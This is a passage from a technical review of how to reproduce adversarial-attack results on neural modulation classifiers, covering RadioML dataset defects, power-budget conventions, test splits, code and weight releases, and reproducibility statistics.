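RadioML 2018.01A contains 1,024-sample windows of 24 modulation schemes at 26 SNR levels from -20 to +30 dB. Snoap, Popescu and Spooner (2023), in *On Deep Learning Classification of Digitally Modulated Signals Using Raw I/Q Data*, count 4,096 windows for each combination of scheme and SNR level, and 2,555,904 in total. DeepSig, which distributes the dataset, describes it as a mixture of simulated signals and over-the-air recordings. According to *A light neural network for modulation detection under impairments* (2020), the recordings come from two general-purpose software radios that transmitted and received indoors. Whether a signal is simulated or recorded matters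 when setting an attacker's power budget, because nobody has the noise-free version of a recording, so its signal power can only be estimated.

### Versions, licence and availability

At least four files have similar names. The oldest, 2016.04C, has 162,060 windows in 11 classes, which can't all be the same size because 162,060 isn't divisible by 11. DeepSig calls RML2016.10a a cleaner version that supersedes it. The change affects VT-CNN2, the target of the 2018 attack, because O'Shea and West wrote that they had optimised it for the April 2016 data and had not yet tuned it at all on 2016.10a.

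Sources disagree about whether RML2016.10b, which has 1.2 million windows, includes the analogue scheme AM-SSB (single-sideband amplitude modulation). DeepSig's download page lists it as the larger version "including AM-SSB". *A light neural network for modulation detection under impairments* says it omits AM-SSB, and *Enhancing Automatic Modulation Recognition for IoT Applications Using Transformers* (2024) counts ten classes rather than eleven, with 6,000 windows per class and SNR. Counting the labels in the file would settle this. The answer slightly affects attack results, because a universal perturbation that drives every input to one label leaves a tenth of the windows correctly classified with ten balanced classes, but an eleventh with eleven.

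Even the class names vary between papers. O'Shea and West list GFSK (a form of frequency-shift keying with smoothed transitions), while *Meta-Learning Guided Label Noise Distillation for Robust Signal Modulation Classification* (2024) and *SigNet* (2020) list BFSK (plain two-frequency keying) instead. For a targeted attack, which aims at one particular wrong label, the report should use the label as it appears in the file.

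On an older page, DeepSig licenses all its datasets under Creative Commons CC BY-NC-SA 4.0, which lets anyone copy and modify the data for non-commercial purposes, with credit and under the same licence. A team may therefore publish the attacked versions of its test windows. A company that wants to use the data commercially has to ask DeepSig for other terms.

DeepSig once promoted the datasets for "original and reproducible research". It now offers them for historical and educational use, provides no support, and recommends that researchers doing new work create their own datasets from real data. A third-party code repository, *DeepSig Datasets*, has a copy of the older page with direct download addresses and links to copies of the generator.

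Despite the distributor's warning, the old files can still be used to check old claims. A team reproducing a claim about VT-CNN2 on RML2016.10a needs that file, because using a better dataset would test a different claim. For a new claim about radio receivers in general, it is hard to justify using data that its distributor advises against.

### Defects that change an attack result

Some of the 128-sample windows in RML2016.10a may not contain enough information to identify their class. *A Learnable Distortion Correction Module for Modulation Recognition* (2018) reports that networks confuse 64-QAM with 16-QAM, and suggests that 128 samples may be too few to capture the features of 64-QAM. At eight samples per symbol, for example, a window holds 16 symbols, so it can show at most 16 of the 64 constellation points.

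Such windows tend to lie near a decision boundary even without an attack. In the extreme case, the network can only guess between the two schemes. They make up 2/11 of the test set, or 18%, so the network gets 9% of the test set right by luck and another 9% wrong. An attacker who designs a perturbation for each window can turn all the lucky guesses into errors with very little power, which lowers accuracy by 9 percentage points. Random noise of the same power corrects about as many guesses as it spoils, so accuracy barely changes. The comparison with jamming, which is meant to guard against exaggerated claims, would then overstate the attack's advantage over noise. A team can check for this effect by reporting accuracy for each class, or by merging the two classes and running the attack again.

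The podcast may cause a similar problem. O'Shea and West say the audio has "some interludes and off times". During a pause, an FM transmitter and an AM transmitter that always sends its carrier both send a bare carrier wave, so a window from a pause can fit either label equally well. If the single-sideband transmitter sends no carrier, its pauses contain only noise, regardless of the labelled SNR. A network trained on such windows could learn to label noise as AM-SSB, and jamming would then make the network more likely to give other signals that label.

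Fading and pauses also make the SNR label an average, from which a particular window may differ by several decibels. Attack scripts often compute the power budget from this label. Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformer with Adversarial Indicator Token against Adversarial Attacks*, do so with a formula that correctly allows for the noise already in the window *x*:

ε² = PNR · ‖x‖² / (SNR + 1),

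where ε is the length of the perturbation and both ratios are plain numbers, not decibels. For a unit-energy window labelled 10 dB and a PNR of 0 dB, ε² is 1/11. If the window's actual SNR is 5 dB, noise makes up 0.24 of its energy, and the perturbation's real PNR is about -4 dB. Errors of this kind partly average out over many windows, but for the three analogue classes they may all go in the same direction whenever the speaker pauses.

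Two datasets can also define SNR differently. According to Snoap and colleagues, RadioML 2018.01A uses total SNR, which counts all the noise in the sampled bandwidth. The independent *CSP Blog* dataset they compared it with uses in-band SNR, which counts only the noise within the signal's own bandwidth. They estimated that the total SNR of the *CSP Blog* signals is about 8 dB below their in-band SNR. If the noise is spread evenly, an 8 dB gap means that the signal fills about a sixth of the sampled bandwidth.

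This affects whether a perturbation counts as weak. Suppose a perturbation has the same power as the total noise (a PNR of 0 dB), which is Sadeghi and Larsson's limit for "nearly imperceptible", but all its power lies within the band of a signal like these. Within that band it is 8 dB stronger than the noise, so a receiver that filters out everything else has a fair chance of detecting it.

O'Shea and West normalise each window to unit energy after adding noise, so the signal and noise share that energy. The signal's share is 0.98 at +18 dB SNR and 0.01 at -20 dB. If an attacker uses one perturbation length for the whole dataset, the PSR is therefore 20 dB higher at -20 dB SNR than at +18 dB. A curve of accuracy against SNR then reflects changes in both noise and relative attack power.

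Researchers often apply a second normalisation. *SigNet* uses RML2016.10a unchanged because it is already scaled to unit energy, but stretches each window of its own simulated dataset so that I and Q each range from -1 to 1. If I originally ranges from -0.2 to 0.2 and Q from -0.1 to 0.1, this multiplies I by 5 and Q by 10. A perturbation with equal power in I and Q before the stretching then has four times as much power in Q as in I, and a PSR measured on the stretched values is not the PSR on the air. Adding the perturbation before the stretching may also change the window's largest and smallest values, which would change the scaling of the whole window.

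### What the name of the dataset leaves open

Two papers that use RML2016.10a can train and test on different signals. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attack on Modulation Classification* (2019) drops the three analogue classes, which leaves 160,000 windows and removes the podcast problem. Random guessing among the remaining eight classes is right 12.5% of the time, compared with 9.1% for all eleven.

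The split between training and test sets also varies. Sadeghi and Larsson trained on half of the windows, as did Zhang and colleagues, while *SigNet* uses 60% for training, 20% for validation (choosing settings) and 20% for testing. *SafeAMC* (2021), a study of adversarial training, uses 70% for training, including a small validation set, and 30% for testing. The table gives the standard error of an accuracy near 50% at one SNR level, assuming that each paper's test windows are spread evenly over the 20 levels.

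| Paper | Share of RML2016.10a for testing | Test windows at one SNR | Standard error at 50% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Larsson, 2018 | 50% | 5,500 | 0.7 points |
| *SigNet* | 20% | 2,200 | 1.1 points |
| *SafeAMC* | 30% | 3,300 | 0.9 points |
| Zhang and colleagues | 50%, of which 1,000 windows at 10 dB for the attacks | 1,000 | 1.6 points |

*SafeAMC* trains on one million windows from RadioML 2018.01A and tests on most of the other 1.56 million. *Efficient Automatic Modulation Classification for Next-Generation Wireless Networks* uses half of the dataset because of hardware limits, with the same number of windows for each modulation scheme. Another team would need the list of selected windows to use the same half.

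Harper, Thornton and Larson (2023) complain in *Automatic Modulation Classification with Deep Neural Networks* that RadioML 2018.01A has no standard split into training and test data. In earlier work, Harper's group had rebuilt a residual network (a deep network with shortcuts between layers) whose original version was about 95% accurate at high SNR. Their version reached at most 93.7%, and they attributed the gap to not having the original split.

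That explanation is probably incomplete. The dataset has 98,304 windows at each SNR. Even if only a tenth of them were in the test set, an accuracy of 95% would have a standard error of 0.2 points, so the random choice of test windows would rarely produce a gap of 1.3 points. A difference in training set size or training procedure could, but the published results are not enough to determine which was responsible. Harper and colleagues have since released their own split with their code.

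The choice of SNR levels matters far more than the split. Harper and colleagues' best classifier is 98.9% accurate at its best SNR but only 63.7% across all SNRs. On RML2016.10a, *A Learnable Distortion Correction Module for Modulation Recognition* found that no technique it compared did better than guessing below -14 dB. Three of the dataset's 20 SNR levels lie below that, so an average over the whole dataset includes 15% of windows on which an attack can barely lower accuracy.

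Phrases such as "positive SNR" also need checking. *A light neural network for modulation detection under impairments* uses only positive SNR and counts 110,000 windows of RML2016.10a. Each SNR level has 11,000 windows, so the count covers ten levels and "positive" must include 0 dB.

### One thousand windows at 10 dB

The results of even a careful recent paper can depend heavily on the choice of test data, as the defence by Zhang and colleagues shows. They use a vision transformer, a network that cuts its input into short patches and learns which patches to relate to one another. They add an "adversarial indicator token" to the patches, which is another learned input whose output indicates whether the signal has been attacked. They train on clean and attacked windows together, using stronger attacks at higher SNR, and weight detection at 0.9 in the loss and classification at 0.1. They design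 their test attacks to cause a wrong label and evade the detector at the same time, which is the right way to test a defence that includes a detector. They report that their design withstands these white-box attacks better than the competing defences they tried.

For the robustness test they attack 1,000 windows at an SNR of 10 dB. The standard error of a measured share *p* among *n* independent windows is

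√(p(1 - p)/n),

which for *p* = 0.5 and *n* = 1,000 is 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about 3 points to either side. If the 1,000 windows are spread evenly over 11 classes, each class has about 91, and the standard error for a single class is 5 points. Using all 5,500 test windows at this SNR would have cut the overall error to 0.7 points. Someone who needs more precision than that has to take windows away from training or generate new ones.

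When two defences face separate samples of 1,000 windows, the difference between their accuracies has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The comparison is more precise if both face attacks on the same windows. Say they disagree on 100 of the 1,000, and the first is right on 60 of these and the second on 40. The difference is 2 points, with a standard error of 1 point. McNemar's test, which Harper and colleagues cite for one of their earlier classifiers, uses only these disagreements. It requires the result for each window, so others can't run it if a paper publishes only the two accuracies.

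Zhang and colleagues compute accuracy over 2,000 inputs, made up of 1,000 clean windows and their attacked versions. They count an attacked window as correct if the network either identifies its modulation or detects the attack. By this definition, a network that is correct on 90% of the clean windows and 30% of the attacked ones has an accuracy of 60%, but its robust accuracy in the usual sense is at most 30%. Someone who compared the 60% with a robust accuracy from another paper would greatly overestimate the defence.

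Their second dataset, RDL2021.12, adds some variety with a different fading model and impulsive noise, meaning occasional large spikes. It has 110,000 windows, all at 10 dB. To limit the spikes, Zhang and colleagues apply a moving median filter and then discard every sample more than one standard deviation from zero. If the values have a bell-shaped distribution, this would remove about a third of them. Zhang and colleagues do not say what replaces the discarded samples, so a team reproducing the work would have to guess.

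### Similar signals from another generator

A test set taken from the same file as the training set comes from the same simulated transmitters and channels. O'Shea and West drew many windows from the output stream of each simulation, so a random split can put windows from one stream in both the training and test sets. High test accuracy may then partly reflect what the network has learned about the simulator.

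Snoap and colleagues trained a residual network and a convolutional network on RadioML 2018.01A and tested both on the *CSP Blog* dataset, then did the reverse. Both datasets include BPSK, QPSK, 8PSK and three sizes of QAM. The *CSP Blog* signals are 32,768 samples long, so they cut each into 32 pieces to match RadioML's 1,024-sample windows. They also scaled all signals to unit power.

When training and test signals came from the same dataset, the residual and convolutional networks both performed well at high SNR. When trained on RadioML 2018.01A and tested on the other dataset, they were correct only about 20% of the time at every SNR, close to the 17% expected from guessing among six schemes. When trained on the other dataset and tested on RadioML 2018.01A, their accuracy rose with SNR, from about 20% to about 50% for the residual network and 60% for the convolutional one. The residual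 network still recognised three of the six schemes, and the convolutional network four.

The different SNR definitions cannot explain the first result, because that curve was flat and an 8 dB sideways shift would leave it unchanged. Snoap and colleagues conclude that the networks learned peculiarities of their training data instead of the features that define a modulation scheme. They think the *CSP Blog* dataset is more varied, with a larger range of pulse shapes, frequency offsets, symbol rates and power levels, which would fit its better performance as training data. They tried only two architectures, both close to designs made for RadioML 2018.01A. They also don't state whether all 32 pieces of a signal stayed on the same side of the split. If the pieces were separated, the accuracy within the *CSP Blog* dataset may be too high.

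The experiment involved no attacks, but it weakens the evidence from any attack tested on a single dataset. If a network recognises 16-QAM by an artefact of the simulator, a weak perturbation may succeed by disturbing that artefact. A network trained on more varied signals might not share this weakness, though it might equally have others. To find out, a team has to retrain the network on independently generated signals and design the attack again. *Synthetic Digitally Modulated Signal Datasets for Automatic Modulation Classification* (Snoap, 2023) offers two datasets that could be used for this, CSPB.ML.2018 and CSPB.ML.2022, each with 14,000 signals for each of eight modulation schemes. Attacking the old network on the new signals would be less informative, because an attack can't reduce accuracy much if the network is right only 20% of the time to begin with.

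A team can also generate a dataset to answer a specific question. *SafeAMC* adds a simulated set of 16 digital schemes, with 10,000 signals per scheme at an SNR of 20 dB. The team knows every transmitted symbol, so it can compare what a network responds to with what the transmitter sent.

### When a simulator replaces the dataset

Channel autoencoders use simulated data, so a second team needs the simulator's code and settings instead of a downloaded file. These include the message distribution, the power constraint, the noise formula with its units, the training and test values of E_b/N_0, the random seeds and the software library versions. The team needs the versions as well as the seeds because the same seed may produce different noise in another version of a library.

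A team that can simulate unlimited test data can make its error bars as narrow as it likes, but this also makes it harder to tell why two curves differ. One remedy is to publish the noise. For the (7,4) autoencoder of the 2019 letter, each test block needs 14 real noise values, so the noise for a million blocks takes up 56 megabytes at single precision. A second team using the same weights, messages, noise and perturbation should get the same decoding errors block by block, except in a few cases where rounding changes the decision.

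Research on modulation classification is moving some way towards this arrangement. TorchSig, an open-source toolkit, generates training and validation datasets from code, and *TorchSig GRCon2025* (2025) describes how it simulates hardware and channel faults such as amplifier compression and phase noise. A paper that uses such a generator has to report the same details as an autoencoder paper or archive the generated signals.

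### Published sets of attacked signals

Some published datasets contain signals that already include an attack. In *A Dataset with Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Wireless Modulation Classification* (Argyriou, 2023), the transmitter has embedded an obfuscating waveform in the signals. The waveform keeps an eavesdropper from extracting clean training data, while the legitimate receiver can still decode the message. It works for single-carrier transmissions and for OFDM, which spreads the data over many carriers. *Dataset with Adversarial Attack on Deep Learning for Modulation Classification* (Argyriou and Varkatzas, 2023) has an almost identical description but was uploaded 14 minutes earlier and has a different DOI (the permanent identifier of a publication). A paper that uses either dataset has to give the DOI because the titles are easy to confuse.

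With such a set, a second team can check how often a given classifier mislabels these signals without rerunning the attack code. It can also train a classifier on them, which is closer to the eavesdropper's situation. If the set includes the clean signals, the team can subtract them from the perturbed signals to verify the perturbation's power.

A fixed set of adversarial signals cannot show that a new network is robust. The attacker designed the signals without knowledge of that network, so high accuracy may only mean that the attack did not transfer. The team also cannot use the set to study other power budgets or universal perturbations from an outside attacker, because in this case the transmitter adds the waveform to its own signal. The team needs the code that produced the attack to study those.

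### Fixing the data

Before training anything, a team can settle the data in six steps and publish the outcome with its results.

1. **Version.** Record the full file name, such as RML2016.10a.tar.bz2, the source and the date of the download. Zhang and colleagues once write "RML2016.19a", evidently a slip, and a file name elsewhere in the paper would remove any doubt.
2. **Checksum.** Compute a SHA-256 checksum, a short string that changes if any byte of the file changes, and publish it. Two teams with the same checksum have the same file.
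3. **Contents.** Count the windows for each label and SNR, and compute the energy of a few windows from the sum of their squared I and Q values. For RML2016.10a the counts should be 1,000 and the energy 1. If a script had divided by the sum of the magnitudes instead, a window of constant amplitude would have an energy of 1/128, and any fixed perturbation would be 21 dB too strong relative to it.
4. **Split.** Publish the indices of the training, validation and test windows. For all 220,000 windows this takes less than a megabyte. Where several windows come from one longer signal, keep them on the same side.
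5. **Normalisation.** Give the formula, state whether it comes before or after the perturbation, and state at which of the two points the PSR applies.
6. **SNR subset.** List the SNR levels, say whether they mean total or in-band SNR, and give the indices of the attacked windows along with the network's answer to each one before and after the attack.

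## Obtaining the model: released code and weights

Once the data is settled, the team needs the network that the attack is supposed to fool. The team can load the authors' trained weights, run their training code to get new ones, or write and train the network from the paper's description.

A team needs the authors' weights to check the attack on the same model. It should first classify the unattacked test windows and compare the accuracy at each SNR with the published curve. If the two differ, the problem lies in the data, the normalisation or the loading of the file, and the team should fix it before running the attack. A channel autoencoder needs the weights of both halves, because a decoder works only with the signals its own encoder learned to send. File size is not a good reason to leave weights out, since the 1,022 parameters of the 2019 letter's MLP take up about four kilobytes at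 single precision.

Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026) point out in *Position*, a paper on verifying machine learning results, that released weights alone reveal little about the training procedure and data behind them, and that some researchers pick the best of several training attempts. Picking the most fragile network would make the results of an attack paper look better, while a defence paper would benefit from the most robust one.

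Retraining the network with the released code tests the training procedure. The code also supplies settings that the text may omit, such as the batch size and number of epochs missing from Sadeghi and Larsson's 2018 paper. The new network will differ somewhat from the original even if everything works, so one run with different results proves little.

An independent implementation tests whether the paper's text is enough to rebuild the model. A team that wants to try this should do it before reading the original code, since its version would not be independent afterward.

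Having more than one released component, such as weights and attack code, helps a team find out why a reproduction failed. Suppose the paper reports that its network is vulnerable, but the team's own network withstands the team's version of the attack. The team can then run its attack on the released weights. If the attack works, the difference probably comes from training. If it fails, the team can run the released attack code on the same weights and, if that succeeds, compare the two attack programs step by step.

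### What radio researchers have released

Sadeghi and Larsson wrote their Jupyter notebooks as step-by-step tutorials to encourage further research. Their repository's README lists no trained weights, software versions or dates. It still describes the 2019 letter as "to appear", so nobody seems to have revised that entry since 2019.

The rfml library, which Flowers and Headley released for a conference tutorial in 2019, can download RML2016.10a, split it with balanced classes and signal-to-noise ratios, train a classifier and attack it with the one-step or the iterated gradient method. Three notebooks cover training, attacks and adversarial training (training on perturbed inputs). As of December 2025, the library's entry in the Ecosyste.ms software catalogue, *Radio Frequency Machine Learning with PyTorch*, dated its last change to 24 September 2024.

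The README's example is a useful first test of an installation. In it, a network trained for three epochs reaches an accuracy of 60.2% over all SNRs and 83.0% at 18 dB. An attack with a signal-to-perturbation ratio of 10 dB lowers the accuracy at 18 dB from 83.1% to 9.2%. This ratio is the inverse of the PSR, so 10 dB here means a PSR of -10 dB. Entering -10 by mistake produces a perturbation with ten times the signal's power, which is 20 dB too strong.

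The example is not evidence about a well-trained receiver. The validation loss was still falling after three epochs, the perturbation is well above the noise (a PNR of 8 dB), and there is no random-noise control. According to the README, the attack script also probably tests on windows from the training set. This seems to have mattered little, because the unattacked accuracy of 83.1% is almost the same as the 83.0% in the training example.

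The rfml library also does not replicate the 2018 attack. Its one-step method changes every I and Q value by the same amount, up or down, whereas Sadeghi and Larsson searched along eleven gradient directions. A team would have to write that search itself. It would also have to compare rfml's convolutional network with VT-CNN2 layer by layer before treating them as the same. Flowers and Headley state that rfml is not the official code for any publication.

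The Ecosyste.ms entry *PyTorch Implementation Modulation Recognition Networks on the RadioML2016 Dataset* describes a separate set of classifiers, last changed in September 2020. The table compares how introductory pages describe the releases that a team checking the 2018 and 2019 papers would probably try first.

| Release | Trained weights | Code | Software versions | Last known change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
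| Sadeghi and Larsson's notebooks | None listed | Notebooks for both papers, plus variations on the 2019 set-up | None listed | No date given |
| RML2016.10a example notebook | None listed | Classifier only; needs fixes | Keras 2 and Theano for one modified copy | No date given |
| rfml | None listed; the example saves its own | Training, gradient attacks and adversarial training | Library version 1.0.1, Python 3.5 or later | September 2024 |

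*On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* (2026) tests neural networks that decode error-correcting codes. It follows the data settings of two earlier designs, ECCT and CrossMPT, and draws the training SNR uniformly between 2 and 8 dB. An appendix lists attack settings, such as 20 steps for the iterated attack, and 50 batches and a learning rate of 0.05 for a universal perturbation. Another of its attacks uses the leading principal component of the gradients, much as Sadeghi and Larsson did in 2018. With these details, another team can attempt much of the experiment without the code.

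Other groups now train one large network on many radio signals and adapt it to particular tasks. *Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) describes tests of three such models, IQFM, WirelessJEPA and LatentWave, in which researchers leave the pretrained weights unchanged and check whether a very simple classifier can recognise signals from the network's internal features. *RFPrompt* (2026) also leaves the weights of the Large Wireless Model unchanged and trains only a small set of additional inputs to make it classify modulation.

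*RFPrompt* measures robustness to unfamiliar hardware, surroundings and recording conditions, not to attacks. *A Comprehensive Survey of Wireless Foundation Models for AI-Native 6G Networks* (2026) lists adversarial robustness as an open challenge, and warns that one perturbation might affect several tasks because they share internal features. There seems to be no established attack result on these models yet for a second team to reproduce.

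To reproduce such results when they appear, a second team will need the exact version of the pretrained network and the small part trained for the task. If the pretrained network is public, the attacker can download it too and compute gradients through most of the target. Calling that attacker "black-box" would be misleading, even if the task-specific part stays secret.

### How released code stops working

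The original example notebook for RML2016.10a trains VT-CNN2, the target of the 2018 attack, but it no longer runs without changes. *DeepSig Datasets* links to three other copies, two with the necessary fixes and one updated to Keras 2 and Theano. (Keras is a library for building neural networks, and Theano is one of the programs that can do its calculations.) The phrase "the RadioML example code" in a paper, without further detail, could therefore refer to any of at least four programs.

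The third copy comes with a claimed accuracy of 84% but no SNR. This is almost certainly the accuracy at high SNR, since the rfml example reaches 84.0% at its best SNR but only 60.2% over the whole dataset. A team that took 84% as the overall accuracy would look for a fault that does not exist.

Some software changes stop a program immediately, so the team notices the errors, though fixing them takes time. *Keras 2 Released*, a forum thread with notes on moving from Keras 1, lists `Convolution2D` among the names to change. TensorFlow 2 removed or moved many TensorFlow 1 functions, which could affect Sadeghi and Larsson's autoencoder notebooks. The instructions for loading RML2016.10a rely on `cPickle`, which exists in Python 2 but not in Python 3.

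A changed default may go unnoticed. Keras can store an image with its channels as either the first or the last axis. An IQ window stored as 1 channel, 2 rows and 128 columns is read in the other order as 1 row, 2 columns and 128 channels. A filter meant to slide along time would then slide across I and Q. Depending on the later layers, the program either stops or trains a different network without warning. The Keras developers' examples assumed channels came first until a change called *Make examples agnostic to image_dim_ordering* made them read the shape from the data.

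This mistake shows up in the parameter count. A layer of 256 filters, each three samples wide, has 1,024 parameters if the input has one channel, but 98,560 if it has 128. Dividing 1 by 2 gives 0 in Python 2 but 0.5 in Python 3, which could also alter the result of a formula for noise or perturbation power without causing an error.

If the old software still installs, the team should run it once before updating anything. The team can save the trained weights and the network's eleven scores for a few hundred windows. The updated program, loaded with the same weights, should produce the same scores up to rounding. The team can then publish the old environment as a container, a package that holds a program and the software versions it needs.

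Links also stop working. The rfml loader depends on DeepSig's site to download the dataset, and it includes a warning that the process may be slow and error-prone. Hicsonmez and colleagues tried to copy the code repositories of papers from five machine learning and computer vision conferences between 2021 and 2025. By their yearly counts, they failed for about 11,000 of 42,000 addresses, or 26%.

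Some of these links were wrong from the start, because a language model picked out the addresses and sometimes chose one for somebody else's software. Older links do seem to fail more often. At four of the five conferences, addresses from 2021 failed more often than those from 2025, for example 34% against 29% at ICML. The exception is NeurIPS, where 27% of the 2021 addresses failed, against 41% of those from 2025. The model found a supposed code address in 96% of the 2025 NeurIPS papers, compared with 66% in 2021, so many of the newer addresses were probably never right.

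### How often researchers release code

Hicsonmez and colleagues analysed 55,377 papers. According to their tables, about 46% had training or test code that they could retrieve, but only 21% had trained weights. For roughly four out of five papers, then, anyone who wants to check a result on the same network has to ask the authors for the weights.

| Conference | Code, 2021 | Code, 2023 | Code, 2025 | Weights, 2025 |
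|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVPR | 39% | 46% | 44% | 26% |
| ICCV | 42% | 48% | 41% | 25% |
| ICLR | 48% | 52% | 51% | 22% |
| ICML | 31% | 42% | 44% | 16% |
| NeurIPS | 38% | 46% | 49% | 17% |

In the counts by Hicsonmez and colleagues, only ICCV shows a large fall in code sharing in 2025, although they report a marked decline at all five conferences. At ICML, the share rose slightly, from 43.7% in 2024 to 44.5%. The 2025 count for NeurIPS looks doubtful. It gives 1,927 papers with training code, 2,079 with test code and 2,608 with at least one of them, whereas in earlier years the last number was barely above the other two. If the true number was around 2,200, the share at NeurIPS did fall, to about 42%.

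They checked the language model's judgements against human ones on 100 papers, and say that the remaining errors lead to a slight overestimate of how much code is available. They found that papers with code received, on average, more than twice as many citations as papers without it, though this may only be because better-known groups release more code.

Counts based on authors' own statements tend to be too high. *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023) examined checklists that authors filled in when submitting language processing papers. Authors reported linking to code in 47.5% of accepted papers, but the estimated true share was 32.8%. In computer graphics, *Code Replicability in Computer Graphics* (2020) found code or a ready-to-run program for 151 of 374 papers, or 40%. The share was 45.4% for purely academic papers and 31.3% for those with industry involvement. *What is the Impact of Releasing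 Code with Publications?* (2023) found that the share of papers with code at leading machine learning, robotics and control conferences at least doubled between 2016 and 2021.

No such count seems to exist for papers on wireless communication, or for the much smaller group on attacks against neural receivers. The nearest is for *IEEE Transactions on Image Processing*, a journal in a neighbouring field. According to *Automatic Analysis of Available Source Code of Top Artificial Intelligence Conference Papers* (2022), one researcher compared the journal's 2004–2006 volumes with its 2017 volume and found a 10% increase in papers with available code. Neither this nor the machine learning figures can substitute for a wireless count, because conference rules and the share of industry authors differ. Checking 100 randomly chosen wireless papers by hand would give the share with available code to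 within about ten percentage points, enough for a first answer.

Evidence of reproducibility in security research is also thin. ASIACCS, a computer security conference, required authors to submit code in 2026 unless they had a valid reason not to. According to Hicsonmez and colleagues, it had no process for evaluating the code that year. Code submission is therefore weak evidence that a paper's results can be reproduced.

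### Whether code is enough, or even necessary

In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) tried to implement 255 papers without looking at the authors' code. He counted an attempt as successful if his own program confirmed at least 75% of a paper's claims, with some tolerance for numerical differences. He succeeded with 162 papers, or 63.5%. Whether the authors had released code made no statistically significant difference to his success rate (p = 0.213).

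Papers that specified their hyperparameters were significantly easier to reproduce, as were papers he could implement after fewer readings. He recalls missing settings as one reason for failure, and Sadeghi and Larsson's two papers also omit settings. He never reproduced a paper that required a computing cluster, but small radio networks don't need one.

Raff also wrote to authors about 50 papers. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied, but only one of the other 24. The replies may have supplied missing details or encouraged him to keep trying, and authors who reply may also write clearer papers. He reproduced 46% of these 50 papers, compared with 68% of the 205 he didn't write about, probably because he wrote mostly when he was stuck. Raff made all of the attempts himself, on papers he found interesting, so the percentages don't carry over directly to another field or team.

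Raff and Farris (2022), in *A Siren Song of Open Source Reproducibility*, argue that released code can do harm. Without it, they say, others must rebuild a method from the text before using it, so methods that don't work drop out and authors have a reason to correct faulty descriptions. When code is available, people can use a method for years without noticing that the text is wrong. Raff and Farris swap the ACM's meanings of "reproduce" and "replicate".

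Their main example is word2vec, a widely used method for representing words as lists of numbers. The steps described in the paper differ from those in its code, and nobody documented this publicly for six years. Another example is Adam, the algorithm Sadeghi and Larsson used to train their autoencoders. Neither the paper on Adam nor its code explains how the default settings were chosen, and later researchers found that changing them could improve results considerably.

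Raff and Farris admit that they have no comparably good evidence that withholding code would have led to better science, and they don't oppose releasing it. Their case has other weaknesses. Researchers found the discrepancy in word2vec by comparing the paper with the code. Without the code, their attempts to reproduce the results would have failed, and they couldn't have told whether the description was wrong or they had made a mistake. Pressure on authors to correct a description also works only if they respond, and about half of those Raff contacted did not.

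Raff tested whether authors who release code also write papers that others can implement. He excluded every paper whose code he had seen beforehand, so his result is little evidence of how useful code is to someone who runs it. This is compatible with Semmelrock and colleagues' point that shared code makes agreement more likely. For the "least BLERs" rule in the 2019 letter, a team needs both the text and the code.

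Even correct independent programs may not agree closely. Raff and Farris cite work from the 1990s in which separate implementations of the same algorithms, given identical inputs, agreed to only one significant figure. If radio simulations typically agreed no more closely than that, researchers could use a reimplementation to check that an attack raises BLER by orders of magnitude, but not that one attack needs a decibel less power than another.

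### Whether to release attack code

Security is a weak reason to withhold code for most of the attacks discussed so far, although Hicsonmez and colleagues accept it as one of several reasons why a team may be unable to publish its software. Releasing the code would save an attacker little work. The one-step gradient method takes only a few lines, and rfml and general attack libraries already include it. To transmit a perturbation designed for VT-CNN2 in simulation, an attacker would still have to deal with the channel and an unknown receiver. Defenders also need the code to test their own networks.

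Withholding the code may not achieve much either. Hicsonmez and colleagues argue that a company that hides code from competitors delays them only a little if the paper has enough detail for someone else to implement the method, and that without this detail the paper has little scientific value. The same applies to attackers, although a short delay can matter when a manufacturer is about to repair a device.

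The objection is much stronger for a universal perturbation that works against a receiver in use, because the file would be a signal ready to transmit. A team could inform the manufacturer first and withhold the waveform until users have received a fix, while publishing the method and a full test on a research network.

For teams that cannot release their code, Hicsonmez and colleagues propose publishing either logs of training and testing or the network's outputs together with the program that computes the reported metric. In a small trial, five experienced reviewers needed about 5 minutes on average to check a short evaluation script, and between 45 minutes and an hour for a longer one.

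For a modulation classifier, the outputs would be a list of test windows, each with its true label, the network's predictions before and after the attack, and the energies of the window and the perturbation. A reader can use this list to recompute the accuracy and check how the team converted its power budget into a PSR, without receiving the perturbation itself. But the team could have invented the list, and even a genuine one cannot show whether the attack works on a newly trained network. Testing a claim about the training recipe still requires the attack code or a description complete enough to reimplement it.

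## Retraining the network: how far attack results depend on training

A team that retrains VT-CNN2 on half of RML2016.10a can match the published accuracy at every SNR and still get a different result under attack, even if nobody made a mistake. Training can produce many different networks that classify the training signals equally well, but some are much easier to fool than others.

### Equal accuracy, unequal margins

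Define the margin *m* of an input as its distance to the nearest decision boundary, with a minus sign if the network already gets the input wrong. Then

clean accuracy = P(m > 0) and robust accuracy = P(m > ε),

where ε is the longest perturbation the attacker can afford. Clean accuracy depends only on the signs of the margins, so two networks can agree on it and differ widely in how many margins exceed ε.

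Suppose a receiver has to tell apart two signals at -1 and +1 on a line, in noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. A boundary at either 0 or 0.5 causes practically no errors, since even the one at 0.5 is five standard deviations from the nearer signal. But an attacker needs a perturbation of length 1 to cross the boundary at 0 and only 0.5, or 6 dB less power, to cross the one at 0.5. Training on such clean signals does little to favour one boundary over the other. If the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5, the boundary at 0.5 would have an error rate of 8%, compared with 2% for the one at 0, and training would move the boundary towards 0.

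In *On the benefits of robust models in modulation recognition*, Maroto, Bovet and Frossard (2021) trained a variant of VT-CNN2 and a residual network to separate BPSK, QPSK, 16-QAM and 64-QAM in simulated signals at an SNR of 20 dB. Both networks classified every unattacked test signal correctly. An iterated gradient attack at a PSR of -20 dB reduced accuracy to 48.5% for the VT-CNN2 variant and 27.9% for the residual network. The accuracy of a conventional classifier built on signal statistics fell from 97.7% to 25.0%.

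*SafeAMC* tested the same two architectures on RadioML 2018.01A at the same PSR and found the opposite ranking. The residual network kept 17.7% accuracy, against 5.1% for the VT-CNN2 variant, which means residual networks can't be called the more fragile design. Neither paper reports repeated training runs, so part of either difference could be chance.

### What each setting changes

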